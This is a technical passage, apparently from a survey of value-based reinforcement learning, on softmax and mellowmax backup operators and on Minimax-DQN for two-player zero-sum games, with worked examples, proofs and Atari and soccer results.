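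Their third problem has many noisy states instead of many noisy actions. DAQ again found the best policy sooner than its rivals, with constants of +0.0001 and +0.0002, and it learned faster as the constants approached zero. The useful constants ranged from −10 to nearly zero across the problems. Lee and Lee chose them by experiment for each problem and give no rule for finding them in a new task.

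Lee and Lee expected their approach to improve deep Q-learning and actor-critic methods, but left this for later research. Maxmin DQN is already the deep form of the max-min version of DAQ without constants. No deep version with the constants, or with the min-max order, appears to have followed. The closest later method is the Deep Double Q-learning of Nagarajan and colleagues, which also trains two Q-functions but has no invented opponent.

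## Softmax DQN: averaging over actions instead of taking the largest value

Double DQN and Maxmin DQN keep the maximum but change the estimates it is taken over. Softmax DQN keeps a single set of estimates and replaces the maximum with a weighted average over all actions, giving more weight to actions with higher estimated values. The target therefore no longer depends entirely on one estimate, which may be the highest only because of its error.

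### Three soft operators

Three operators of this kind are common. For m actions and a setting β > 0, called the inverse temperature, they are:

- **Boltzmann average:** Σₐ p(a) Q(a), with weights p(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(b))
- **Log-sum-exp:** (1/β) log Σₐ exp(βQ(a))
- **Mellowmax:** (1/β) log[ (1/m) Σₐ exp(βQ(a)) ]

The weights p(a) are called softmax weights, and "the softmax operator" usually means the Boltzmann average. Asadi and Littman (2016) proposed mellowmax as a replacement for this average in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*.

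For two actions worth 1 and 0, the maximum is 1 and the mean is 0.5. The soft operators give:

| β | Boltzmann average | Log-sum-exp | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.001 | 0.863 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.931 |

The Boltzmann average, mellowmax and log-sum-exp all approach the maximum as β grows. As β approaches zero, the first two approach the mean, while log-sum-exp grows without limit.

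Mellowmax is log-sum-exp minus (log m)/β. Log-sum-exp can exceed the maximum by up to this amount, and mellowmax can fall short of it by up to the same amount. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors accumulation and dilution, and studies tasks in which an agent builds an object, such as a protein, one piece at a time. Log-sum-exp can value a choice that leads to many mediocre proteins above one that leads to a single excellent protein. Mellowmax avoids this overestimation but reduces the excellent protein's value at every branching between the finished protein and the start.

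Bootstrapping repeats these errors. For example, if a state has two actions that both return to it with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.99, its true value is 100. Log-sum-exp with β = 1 adds log 2 at every backup, so the estimate converges to about 169.

### Why the Boltzmann average can misbehave

Log-sum-exp and mellowmax are non-expansions, which means that changing each action value by at most d changes their output by at most d. This follows because raising any action value never lowers the output, and raising all the values by d raises it by exactly d. Each changed value lies between the original minus d and the original plus d, so the new output is within d of the old one.

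The Boltzmann average lacks this property because it can change by more than any of its inputs. With β = 1, action values of 2 and 0 give an average of 1.762, and values of 3 and 0 give 2.858. Raising one value by 1 therefore raises the average by 1.096, which is still about 1.085 after discounting by 0.99.

The two-state task of Ren and colleagues shows what can follow. In state 0, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a state worth 100, and staying forever is worth 110. With no noise at all, repeated updates of the value of state 0 have these fixed points:

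| β | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.12, 104.24 and 109.95 | 100.11 |
| 10 | 110.00 | 103.07 |

With β = 1, the middle Boltzmann value is the threshold that determines which of the other two a learner reaches. A learner that starts with all its values at zero ends at 100.12, where it gives staying a weight of only 55.5 per cent.

Asadi and Littman published the first example of a decision process with two fixed points under the Boltzmann average. They ran SARSA on it using a softmax policy with β = 16.55, which makes the average target a Boltzmann average. The estimates moved back and forth between the two fixed points and never settled. Such cases may be uncommon. Repeated Boltzmann updates failed to converge within 1,000 iterations on eight of 200 randomly generated decision processes, and three of the 200 had more than one fixed point. Mellowmax had neither problem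 on any of them.

### The wrong fixed point

The table also shows that a unique fixed point is not necessarily good. With β = 10, mellowmax converges reliably to 103.07, while the Boltzmann average, which has no such guarantee, reaches 110. When one of two actions is clearly better, mellowmax subtracts almost (log 2)/β from the maximum at each step, which adds up to a large amount over many steps. Any operator that returns less than the maximum will undervalue states in which the agent could choose well.

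Song, Parr and Carin (2019), in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, bounded this loss for the Boltzmann average in a table with exact expected updates. In the limit, the estimates never exceed the optimal values, and they fall short by at most

[γ(m − 1)/(1 − γ)] × max{ 1/(β + 2), 2Q_max/(1 + exp(β)) },

where Q_max is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The result holds even if the estimates never converge. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1 and β = 10, the bound is 8.25 for two actions. For 18 actions it is 140, which says little, since no value can exceed 100. Song and colleagues also proved that the loss shrinks exponentially as β grows when the gaps between actions are fixed. Mellowmax's loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/β.

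Lower value estimates do not always lead to worse play. With the lower value of 100.12 in the two-state task, staying still has a higher estimate than leaving, so a greedy agent stays. But suppose an agent can stop for 0.8 or enter a state whose actions are worth 1 and 0. With β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the Boltzmann target for entering is 0.72, so the agent stops and misses the extra 0.19 it would get by entering and taking the better action.

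### How much overestimation the average removes

The reason to accept this cost is that the operators are less sensitive to positive errors. Take two actions whose estimates are each off by +1 or −1 with equal probability, as in the earlier comparison with the double estimator. With β = 1, the average errors are:

| Gap between the actions | Maximum | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax | Log-sum-exp |
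|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.38 | +0.22 | +0.91 |
| 1 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.20 | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.59 | +0.10 |

The Boltzmann average is almost unbiased when the gap is 1, but it still overestimates when the actions are tied and underestimates when one is much better than the others. Log-sum-exp overestimates more than the maximum in every row, so softening the maximum does not by itself reduce overestimation.

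Song and colleagues proved a general result for a state in which all actions have the same true value. The Boltzmann average never overestimates more than the maximum does, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest input. The overestimation rises steadily with β, because the slope of the Boltzmann average with respect to β is the variance of the estimates under the softmax weights, which is never negative. If the highest and lowest estimates differ by d, the operator removes at least

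d / (m exp(βd)).

For estimates of 1 and −1 with β = 1, this bound guarantees a reduction of 0.135, and the actual reduction is 0.238. Song and colleagues state the bound with the largest spread that occurs at any point in learning, but their proof supports it only for the spread of the estimates being averaged, since averaging equal estimates gives no reduction.

### Softmax targets on Atari

Song and colleagues then replaced the maximum in DQN's target with the Boltzmann average and left the rest of the algorithm alone. The agent still acted ε-greedily, so the operator could affect play only through the values it learned. They also tested mellowmax. These are average scores over five random seeds:

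| Game | DQN | Boltzmann average | Mellowmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 8,332 | 11,307 | 11,776 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,369 | 2,857 | 2,459 |
| Crazy Climber | 90,923 | 106,422 | 99,601 |
| Breakout | 255 | 346 | 356 |
| Asterix | 197 | 8,868 | 11,204 |
| Seaquest | 4,090 | 8,067 | 6,476 |

Mellowmax and the Boltzmann average both outperformed the maximum on all six games, and the Boltzmann average did about as well as mellowmax despite its weaker guarantees. On Asterix, DQN's value estimates and gradients exploded, and the soft targets prevented this. The soft targets also produced lower value estimates than DQN's, as the theory predicts. Lower estimates lead to smaller gradients, so the improvement may come partly from steadier training.

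Song and colleagues chose β from 1, 5 and 10 separately for each game, while DQN had nothing to tune. Their results for Double DQN show how much this matters. The Boltzmann average suits Double DQN because one network can supply the weights and the other the values, whereas mellowmax does not directly provide a set of weights. On Q*bert, Ms. Pacman, Crazy Climber and Breakout, all three settings beat ordinary Double DQN, so tuning does not explain the improvement there. The other two games were more sensitive:

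| Game | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | Double DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 3,477 | 10,266 | 6,588 | 5,524 |
| Seaquest | 272 | 2,701 | 6,254 | 5,695 |

With β = 5, the score nearly doubled on Asterix and halved on Seaquest. With β = 1, the value estimates on Asterix were so low that Song and colleagues suspected harmful underestimation.

### Changing the operator during training

No fixed β suits every game, so several methods change β as the agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates* (2019) proves that repeated Boltzmann updates converge to the optimal values if β grows without limit, even if the operator is not always a non-expansion.

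Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Bou-Ammar (2017), in *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a mellowmax target and set β to one divided by a running average of the loss. The target is close to the mean early in training, when the errors are large, and moves towards the maximum as they shrink. On 20 Atari games, the median of the method's best scores was 136 per cent of the human level, compared with 127 for DQN and 106 for Double DQN. They used only two random seeds per game, and their method came first on 11 of the 20. Song and colleagues also tried raising β gradually, but found no better policy than with a constant β.

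*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* goes in the opposite direction. The optimality operator is the update that uses the maximum. The policy-evaluation operator averages over the actions of the current policy π instead, and so estimates what that policy earns. The method mixes the two:

y = r + γ[ w maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + (1 − w) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) ],

where w falls linearly from 1 to 0 during training. Early on, the maximum lets the estimates move towards the optimal values without waiting for the policy to improve, and any overestimation encourages exploration. Later, when the policy should be nearly settled, the average removes the bias. In a small tabular test with noisy values, the mixture learned faster than policy evaluation alone and ended with less bias than the maximum.

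For robot control, where a network cannot take a maximum over infinitely many actions, the method changes the loss function. At a level of 0.9, the loss weights errors nine times as heavily when the target is above the estimate as when it is below. If targets of 1 and 0 are equally likely, the best estimate is 0.9. At a level of 0.5, the best estimate is the mean of the targets. The full algorithm, Annealed Q-learning, starts at a high level and lowers it to 0.5.

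On ten locomotion tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, this change raised TD3's average from 493 to 740. It also raised the average of soft actor-critic (SAC), a method that rewards randomness in the policy, from 658 to 746. A further test with SAC compared fixed and falling levels:

| Starting level | Kept fixed | Lowered to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 731 | 720 |
| 0.8 | 683 | 742 |
| 0.9 | 588 | 746 |
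| 0.95 | 365 | 736 |

The best fixed level performs almost as well as the best falling one, so the main benefit of lowering the level over time is that the starting level hardly matters.

Annealed Q-learning may be able to move away from the maximum because it has a separate actor, which keeps improving the policy even when the target only evaluates it. In DQN, the policy comes directly from the action values, so the target itself has to favour high-valued actions. This may be why the other method moves towards the maximum. The Annealed Q-learning experiments cover only continuous control, so they do not show that moving away from the maximum would help DQN on Atari.

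### A player who makes mistakes

In game theory, softmax weights describe a logit quantal response. A player who responds this way usually picks the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and makes large mistakes less often than small ones. With β = 1, the player picks the worse of two actions 27 per cent of the time if its value is lower by 1, and 5 per cent of the time if its value is lower by 3. A Boltzmann target is therefore correct for an agent that will keep making such mistakes.

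The same behaviour arises if the player sees each value with an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, and always picks the action with the highest value it sees. If the errors average zero and have scale 1/β, the player chooses each action with exactly its softmax probability. The highest value the player sees then averages to the log-sum-exp, and the true value of the chosen action averages to the Boltzmann average. For true values of 1 and 0 with β = 1, the highest value seen is 1.313 on average, but the player receives only 0.731 on average.

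The difference of 0.582 is the disappointment that the optimizer's curse describes. Log-sum-exp therefore includes the maximisation bias, while the Boltzmann average is what a double estimator would give on average with Gumbel errors. This is why the Boltzmann average and the double estimator can both have several fixed points in the same task. The values in a softmax DQN are already noisy estimates, and the operator corresponds to a choice between them with further errors.

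When both players in a game respond like this, each to the other's actual mixture, the result is a quantal response equilibrium. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced it in 1995, and *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) describes it as an equilibrium for players whose payoffs contain Gumbel noise. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes that in a zero-sum game, the equilibrium is unique for each β.

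Suppose that in matching pennies the agent wins 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. At the Nash equilibrium, the agent shows heads a third of the time, because the opponent avoids heads. At the quantal response equilibrium with β = 1, it shows heads 47 per cent of the time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends quantal response equilibrium for modelling people, whose play often departs from Nash equilibrium.

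### An imagined adversary

In a second game-theoretic interpretation, mellowmax is the value of a game against an adversary who can tamper with the rewards. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derived this interpretation for a single decision. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, extended the analysis to sequences of decisions and to other operators.

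The agent chooses a mixed strategy π over its m actions. The adversary then subtracts an amount c(a) from the value of each action, where a negative c(a) is a gift. Subtracting is expensive, and the price grows exponentially. The agent receives

Σₐ π(a)[Q(a) − c(a)] + (1/β)[ (1/m) Σₐ exp(βc(a)) − 1 ],

where the second term is the price the adversary pays. The agent maximizes this total and the adversary minimizes it. The solution takes three steps:

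1. For a given π, setting the derivative with respect to c(a) to zero gives exp(βc(a)) = mπ(a), so c(a) = (1/β) log(mπ(a)). The adversary takes most from the actions that the agent favours.
2. With these amounts, the exponentials average 1 and the price is zero. The agent is left with Σₐ π(a)Q(a) − (1/β) Σₐ π(a) log(mπ(a)). The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and the uniform distribution, a measure of how far the two are apart.
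3. Write p for the softmax weights and M for the mellowmax of Q. By definition, Q(a) = M + (1/β) log(mp(a)). Substituting this leaves M minus 1/β times the KL divergence between π and p. A divergence is never negative and is zero only if π = p, so the agent does best with the softmax strategy and receives exactly M.

The first two steps apply convex duality, which lets us write a convex penalty on π, here the KL divergence, as the result of an opponent's best choice.

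At the solution, c(a) = Q(a) − M, so Q(a) − c(a) = M for every action. The adversary makes all the actions equally good, as an opponent does at a Nash equilibrium when the agent mixes over its actions. For values of 1 and 0 with β = 1, the adversary subtracts 0.38 from the first action's value and adds 0.62 to the second's, so both equal 0.62. If the agent always chose the first action, the adversary would subtract 0.69 from its value, and the agent would receive 0.31. If the agent chose each action half the time, it would receive 0.5.

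The same calculation shows why log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum if we replace the KL divergence with the negative of the entropy, a measure of how random π is. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that the corresponding adversary can only increase the rewards, so they prefer the KL version for analysing robustness. In the example, the adversary adds 0.31 to the first action's reward and 1.31 to the second's, which brings both to 1.31.

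The softmax strategy is guaranteed to earn at least M under any changes to the rewards for which the average of exp(βc(a)) is at most 1. However, β sets the size of these changes, and the errors in a network's estimates may be much larger in some states than in others.

This adversary is only a mathematical interpretation of the operator. There is no second player, and the learner never computes the amounts c(a). Like the invented opponent that picks among estimators in Maxmin DQN, the adversary has no goals in the task and no effect on the next state. In the earlier example of matching pennies, the softmax DQN of Song and colleagues would still show heads almost every time, because it acts ε-greedily. A softmax policy with β = 1 would show heads 60 per cent of the time and lose only 0.2 a round to an opponent who switched to tails, but the calculation of its probabilities doesn't account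 for the opponent's incentives.

Soft operators can also apply to games with a real opponent. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation* (2020) builds on a two-player version of soft Q-learning, in which the action values depend on both players' moves. A negative inverse temperature for the opponent turns its soft maximum into a soft minimum.

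## Minimax-DQN: solving a matrix game in the target

The invented opponents in Maxmin DQN and mellowmax take no actions in the task itself. An agent that faces a real opponent has to learn the value of each of its actions against each action the opponent could take. Minimax Q-learning, which Littman proposed in 1994, stores these values in a table, and Minimax-DQN estimates them with a neural network.

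### Minimax Q-learning

The table has an entry Q(s,a,o) for every state and every pair of actions, a for the agent and o for the opponent. The agent therefore needs to see the opponent's action after each step, as well as the reward r and the next state s′. It then updates one entry:

Q(s,a,o) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a,o) + α [ r + γ val Q(s′,·,·) ].

Here val is the value of the stage game, the payoff that the agent's best mixed strategy guarantees. Changing an entry changes the stage game at s, so the agent solves that game again and stores the new strategy and value. It draws each action from the stored strategy for the current state. In Littman's experiments, the agent explored by taking a uniformly random action 20 per cent of the time.

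If the opponent has only one action, val is the ordinary maximum and the algorithm is Q-learning. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he could not prove convergence in 1994. The proof came later, from his work with Szepesvári on non-expansions. Shapley had already shown in 1953, four years before MDPs appeared, that repeated exact updates converge in such games.

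### One stage game, four targets

Suppose that the stage game at s′ has these payoffs to the agent, who picks the row while the opponent picks the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −2 | 1 |

With r = 0 and γ = 0.9, four backup operators give four different targets:

| Operator | Output | Target | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over all cells | 3 | 2.7 | The opponent helps the agent |
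| Pure max-min | −1 | −0.9 | The opponent sees the agent's move first |
| Pure min-max | 1 | 0.9 | The agent sees the opponent's move first |
| Value of the game | 1/7 | 0.129 | Both move at once |

"Pure" means each player chooses a single action instead of mixing. The worst payoffs in the two rows are −1 and −2, so pure max-min is −1. The best payoffs in the two columns are 3 and 1, so pure min-max is 1.

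A wrong target can cause the agent to make wrong decisions earlier in the game. Suppose the agent can stop or go on to s′, where both players move at once, and going on is worth 0.129. If stopping yields −0.5, pure max-min makes the agent stop even though going on is worth more. If stopping yields 0.5, pure min-max makes it go on, which reduces its expected return from 0.5 to 0.129.

Bootstrapping magnifies the differences. If the players repeat this game forever and the table gives the rewards for each round, the true value is (1/7)/(1 − 0.9), or about 1.43. Repeated backups with the maximum over all cells approach 30. With pure max-min they approach −10, and with pure min-max they approach 10.

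### The linear programme

A linear programme maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For a stage game, the unknowns are the agent's probabilities π(a) and a guaranteed payoff v. The programme is to maximise v subject to:

- Σₐ π(a) Q(s,a,o) ≥ v for every opponent action o
- Σₐ π(a) = 1
- π(a) ≥ 0 for every agent action a

One constraint per opponent action is enough, even though the opponent may also randomize. For a fixed π, a randomized reply gives the agent a weighted average of its payoffs against the individual actions, which is never below the smallest of those payoffs.

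In the example, let p be the probability of playing top. The constraints for the two columns are:

- **Left:** 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 ≥ v
- **Right:** −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p ≥ v

The payoff against left rises with p and the payoff against right falls, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they are equal, which is when 7p = 3. The agent should therefore play top with probability 3/7 and bottom with probability 4/7, which earns 1/7 against either column.

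The opponent solves the dual of this programme, choosing the mixture that minimises the agent's maximum expected payoff. If the opponent plays left with probability q, top gives the agent 4q − 1 and bottom gives 1 − 3q. Both equal 1/7 at q = 2/7. This matches the payoff the agent can guarantee, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium.

Minimax Q-learning solves such a programme at every step, which Littman acknowledged takes a lot of computation. He suggested approximate or iterative solutions, since a single update changes the programme only slightly.

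### Why simultaneous moves call for mixing

Suppose instead that the opponent sees the agent's action before replying. A mixture π then earns

Σₐ π(a) minₒ Q(s,a,o).

This is an average of the row minima, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The agent does best by always choosing the row with the largest minimum, so pure max-min is the correct operator. In the example, the 3/7–4/7 mixture would earn −11/7 against an opponent who sees each move, which is worse than the −1 from always playing top.

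When both players move at once, the opponent may know the agent's probabilities but not the action drawn from them. It has to pick one column for both rows, so the mixture earns

minₒ Σₐ π(a) Q(s,a,o).

This is never less than the previous expression, and in the example its best value is 1/7, so the agent gains 8/7 by hiding its move. Players alternate turns in games such as draughts, backgammon and Go, so these games need only the pure operators, which take much less computation.

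### A DQN with exact estimates still loses

Suppose a plain DQN learns the same game against an opponent who picks left and right with equal probability. The network has one output for each row. With perfect estimates, the outputs are (3 − 1)/2 = 1 for top and (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 for bottom, so the agent plays top every time.

A column player who notices this will always play right, and the agent will lose 1 per round. Its exploitability is 1/7 − (−1) = 8/7. Double DQN, Maxmin DQN and averaging would also choose top.

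If the agent keeps learning, it will eventually switch to bottom, which earns 1 against right. The opponent can then switch to left, and the agent loses 2 per round until it switches back. Littman's retrospective mentions critics who asked whether an agent that can keep adapting needs to randomise at all. The 1994 paper had already noted the danger that an opponent could lead such an agent into learning a poor policy and then exploit it.

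Equilibrium play protects the agent against a strong opponent but gives up most of what it could win from a weak one. Against the random opponent, the 3/7–4/7 mixture earns 1/7 per round, while always playing top earns 1.

### The soccer experiment

Littman tested both algorithms on a small soccer game in which two players move on a four-by-five grid. Each turn, both players choose to stand still or move one square north, south, east or west, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and loses the ball if carrying it. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

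An attacker facing a defender in this game has to be unpredictable, because the defender can block any fixed choice forever by standing in the right square. An attacker who chooses randomly between standing still and stepping aside will eventually get an opening.

There are 760 combinations of positions and ball possession. Minimax Q-learning stores 25 values for each, one for every pair of actions, and Q-learning stores five. Littman trained two policies with each algorithm for a million steps, one against a random opponent and one against another learner of the same kind. The policies then played three kinds of opponent. The third was a challenger, a Q-learner trained specifically to beat the policy while the policy stayed fixed. These are the percentages of completed games that each policy won:

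| Opponent in the test | Minimax, trained against random | Minimax, trained against minimax | Q-learning, trained against random | Q-learning, trained against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written rules | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Own challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0 | 0 |

The Q-learner trained against another Q-learner looks like the best of the four against the random player and the hand-written rules, but Littman found that its defence happened to be perfect against those particular rules. Both Q-learners lost every completed game to their challengers. Each challenger faced a fixed policy, so its problem was an ordinary MDP, which Q-learning is designed to solve.

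Equilibrium play would win half its games in the long run, because the rules are the same for both sides. The minimax policies won less than half, so a million steps were not enough for them to converge. They may also be easier to exploit than the table shows, because a better-trained challenger might win more often.

If the training opponent never visits some part of the field, the values there remain unlearned, and the policy may play very badly in a later test. Littman's retrospective also reports a complaint that play on a rectangular grid stays mostly in the middle of the field.

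### From a table to a network

*A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) combines minimax Q-learning with DQN. In Minimax-DQN, a network approximates Q(s,a,o) by outputting a value for every pair of the two players' actions. If both players had full Atari joysticks, the network would output 18 × 18 = 324 values per state instead of 18.

Training works as in DQN, with two changes. The replay buffer also stores the opponent's action o. For each transition in a batch, the learner uses the target network to compute the payoff table at s′, solves its linear programme and sets

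y = r + γ val Q(s′,·,·;θ⁻).

With a batch of 32, Minimax-DQN solves 32 linear programmes per step. It does not need to differentiate through them because the gradient step treats the target as a constant, as in DQN.

The table now contains predictions for cells that the players may rarely have reached, and one bad prediction can change the solution completely. Suppose the network predicts a payoff of 2 instead of −1 for top and right, because the training opponent seldom played right. Top then appears to guarantee 2. The target becomes 1.8 instead of 0.129, and the agent plays top every time, as the plain DQN does. Smaller random errors also shift the value of a game.

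### The error bound and its assumptions

Fan and colleagues proved a bound for a simplified algorithm that works in K rounds. In each round, it collects n new transitions, computes their targets with the current network and fits a new network to those targets. After the last round, the agent plays the equilibrium strategy of the final payoff tables. The bound limits this strategy's exploitability, which is how much less it earns than true equilibrium play when the opponent responds as well as possible, averaged over a chosen distribution of states and actions.

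The bound is the sum of two parts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors in the statistical part, they are:

- **Statistical error:** φ · γ/(1 − γ)² · |A| · |O| · n⁻ᶜ
- **Algorithmic error:** 4γᴷ⁺¹ R_max/(1 − γ)²

|A| and |O| are the numbers of actions of the two players, and R_max is the largest possible reward. The number φ measures how poorly the training data cover the states and actions that the players could reach. The exponent c depends on how smooth the values are and on how many numbers describe a state.

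The algorithmic error comes from stopping after a finite number of rounds, and it shrinks by a factor of γ with each extra round. With rewards of up to 1, it falls below 0.1 after 78 rounds for γ = 0.9 and after about 1,280 rounds for γ = 0.99.

The statistical error comes from fitting a network to limited data, and more rounds do not reduce it. In the simplest case, c = β/(2β + d), where d is the number of inputs and β is the degree of smoothness. With four inputs and β = 2, c is 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For a stack of Atari frames, d is 28,224 and c is practically zero. The theorem can give a much better rate if the values are built in stages that each depend on only a few inputs. It is unknown whether Atari values have this structure.

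The theorem relies on four main assumptions:

- The transitions are independent samples from one fixed distribution.
- That distribution covers whatever the two players could reach under any pair of policies, so that φ is finite.
- Each fit finds the best network in its class.
- A backup applied to any network in the class gives a smooth function that the class can approximate well.

A replay buffer filled by two improving players satisfies the first two only roughly, and gradient descent does not guarantee the third. Fan and colleagues ran no experiments with the algorithm, so their work doesn't show that Minimax-DQN learns well in practice. It does show that the DQN analysis keeps its form when the value of a game replaces the maximum, with |A| · |O| in place of |A|.

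Ke, Wen and Zhang (2024), in *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, analysed a learner that updates after every step of one long game. They proved that, with a very wide network, about 1/ε samples reduce the mean squared error to ε, apart from the error due to the network's limits. Their target also uses pure max-min, although they describe simultaneous moves, so in the worked example it would be −0.9 instead of 0.129.

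Another of their assumptions is very demanding because it requires the data to resemble what the max-min choices would produce for every possible setting of the weights. In a table, where each pair of actions has its own parameter, the players must therefore choose every pair with a probability above γ². With γ = 0.9, each pair would need a probability above 0.81, which at most one pair can have.

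### Modelling the opponent

In *Reinforcement Learning In Two Player Zero Sum Simultaneous Action Games*, Phillips (2021) built two agents on Minimax-DQN that try to win more than the equilibrium guarantees. The published pseudocode for the basic algorithm again uses pure max-min, both for the target and for choosing actions, so in the worked example the algorithm would play top every time.

The Best Response Agent (BRAT) trains a second network to predict the opponent's next action, then picks the row with the highest expected payoff against that prediction. In the worked example, it plays top whenever the predicted probability of left is above 2/7. Phillips tried two targets for BRAT, one based on the predicted opponent and one on max-min, and the max-min target generally worked better.

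The other agent, Meta-Nash DQN, feeds the opponent's past behaviour into a recurrent network. The output is an extra input to the Q-network, so the payoff table can differ between opponents. The agent computes the table's equilibrium and samples its action from the resulting mixed strategy.

Phillips entered both in a round-robin tournament of repeated matching pennies, along with Q-learning and three other learning methods. Each match lasted 50 episodes of 100 rounds, and Phillips averaged the results over 25 random initialisations. Meta-Nash DQN stayed close to zero throughout, while BRAT slowly improved, probably because its predictions became more accurate.

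Equilibrium play earns 0 in matching pennies, but so does an agent that has learned nothing and shows heads half the time. The worked game would separate the two a little better, since the equilibrium guarantees 1/7 there and an even mixture guarantees only 0. The other tests used a grid world in which one or three predators chase a prey. Phillips found that the methods did not scale well to larger games such as Google Research Football, a simulated football match.

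### Speeding up the updates

Solving many linear programmes makes each update expensive, so it would help to need fewer updates. Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019), in *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, adapted a technique called successive over-relaxation, which moves an estimate further than the ordinary update would. Their target is

y = w [ r + γ val Q(s′,·,·) ] + (1 − w) val Q(s,·,·),

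where w is the relaxation parameter. With w = 1 this is the usual target. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the new estimate and the current value of the state.

The entries of the table converge to different numbers, but the game's value and equilibrium strategies stay the same. Let V(s) be the correct value of state s. Each final entry is w times the ordinary entry plus (1 − w)V(s). Multiplying every payoff by w and adding a constant changes the value of the game in the same way, so it becomes wV(s) + (1 − w)V(s) = V(s). With w = 1.2, the table in the worked example has rows (3.571, −1.229) and (−2.429, 1.171). The solution still has probabilities 3/7 and 4/7, and the value is still 1/7.

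Each full update multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − w(1 − γ), compared with γ for the standard method. This holds if w is at most 1/(1 − γp), where p is the smallest probability, over all states and pairs of actions, that the game stays in the same state. If γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, w can be about 1.22, which gives a factor of 0.878. The error then falls to a tenth in 18 updates, compared with 22 for the standard method. If any pair of actions is certain to change the state, p is zero, so w cannot exceed 1 and no speed-up is guaranteed.

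Diddigi and colleagues tested the tabular method on randomly generated games with γ = 0.6 and a positive p. After 1,000 iterations, a version that estimates the best w from its own data reduced the average error from 0.68 to 0.49 with 10 states, from 1.67 to 1.43 with 20 states, and from 3.99 to 3.75 with 50 states. The relative gain shrinks as the number of states grows, probably because a larger random game is less likely to stay in the same state.

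*Deep SOR Minimax Q-Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Game* (Gautam, Mandal and Bhatnagar, 2025) replaces the table with a network. Its method also holds the agent's mixed strategy fixed for 500 steps at a time and computes each target from the opponent's best reply to that strategy. An outdated strategy lowers the target. In the worked example, an even mixed strategy guarantees 0, so the target with w = 1 and r = 0 would be 0 instead of 0.129.

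The convergence theorem replaces the network with a weighted sum of fixed features. With high probability, the error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. The theorem assumes that the expected update is a contraction, the property most in doubt when a learner approximates its values.

The experiments used γ = 0.95 on two grid games, Littman's soccer and one in which a guard tries to intercept an invader. The baseline was an earlier minimax network without over-relaxation. These are some of the average training losses after convergence:

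| Method | Guard, 49 states | Guard, 121 states | Soccer, 49 states | Soccer, 121 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.862 | 0.102 | 0.140 | 0.177 |
| w = 1.2 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| w = 1.7 | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.252 |
| w = 2.0 | 0.151 | 0.103 | 0.038 | 0.356 |
| w = 2.5 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 0.046 | 0.039 |

Setting w to 1.2 lowered the loss by 51 to 88 per cent. Larger values gave erratic results, and some did worse than the baseline in the larger version of each game.

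All these settings are outside the range the tabular theorem covers for soccer. When two players move freely in open field, the state always changes, so p is zero and w should not exceed 1. For example, suppose two states always lead to each other, and one value is too high by 1 while the other is too low by 1. With γ = 0.95 and w = 1.2, a full update turns these errors into −1.34 and +1.34. Small learning steps can still shrink the errors, but raising w then has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. Gautam and colleagues report only one learning rate, so the baseline might have improved as much with a higher one.

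The loss is also a weak measure of success. It compares the network's estimates with targets computed from its own earlier estimates, so the two can match closely even when the estimates are wrong. Littman trained challengers against his finished agents in 1994, and later researchers did the same for Nash-DQN, a related method, on two-player Atari games. Gautam and colleagues did not, so their results do not show whether over-relaxation makes an agent harder to beat.

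## A game of pure noise: whether equilibrium targets overestimate

Minimax-DQN still solves its stage games with noisy estimates. The value of a game contains a maximum over the agent's mixed strategies, which tends to select payoffs that are too high, and a minimum over the opponent's actions, which tends to select payoffs that are too low. A stage game whose true payoffs are all 0 can show which effect is larger, because its true value is 0 and any other computed value is error.

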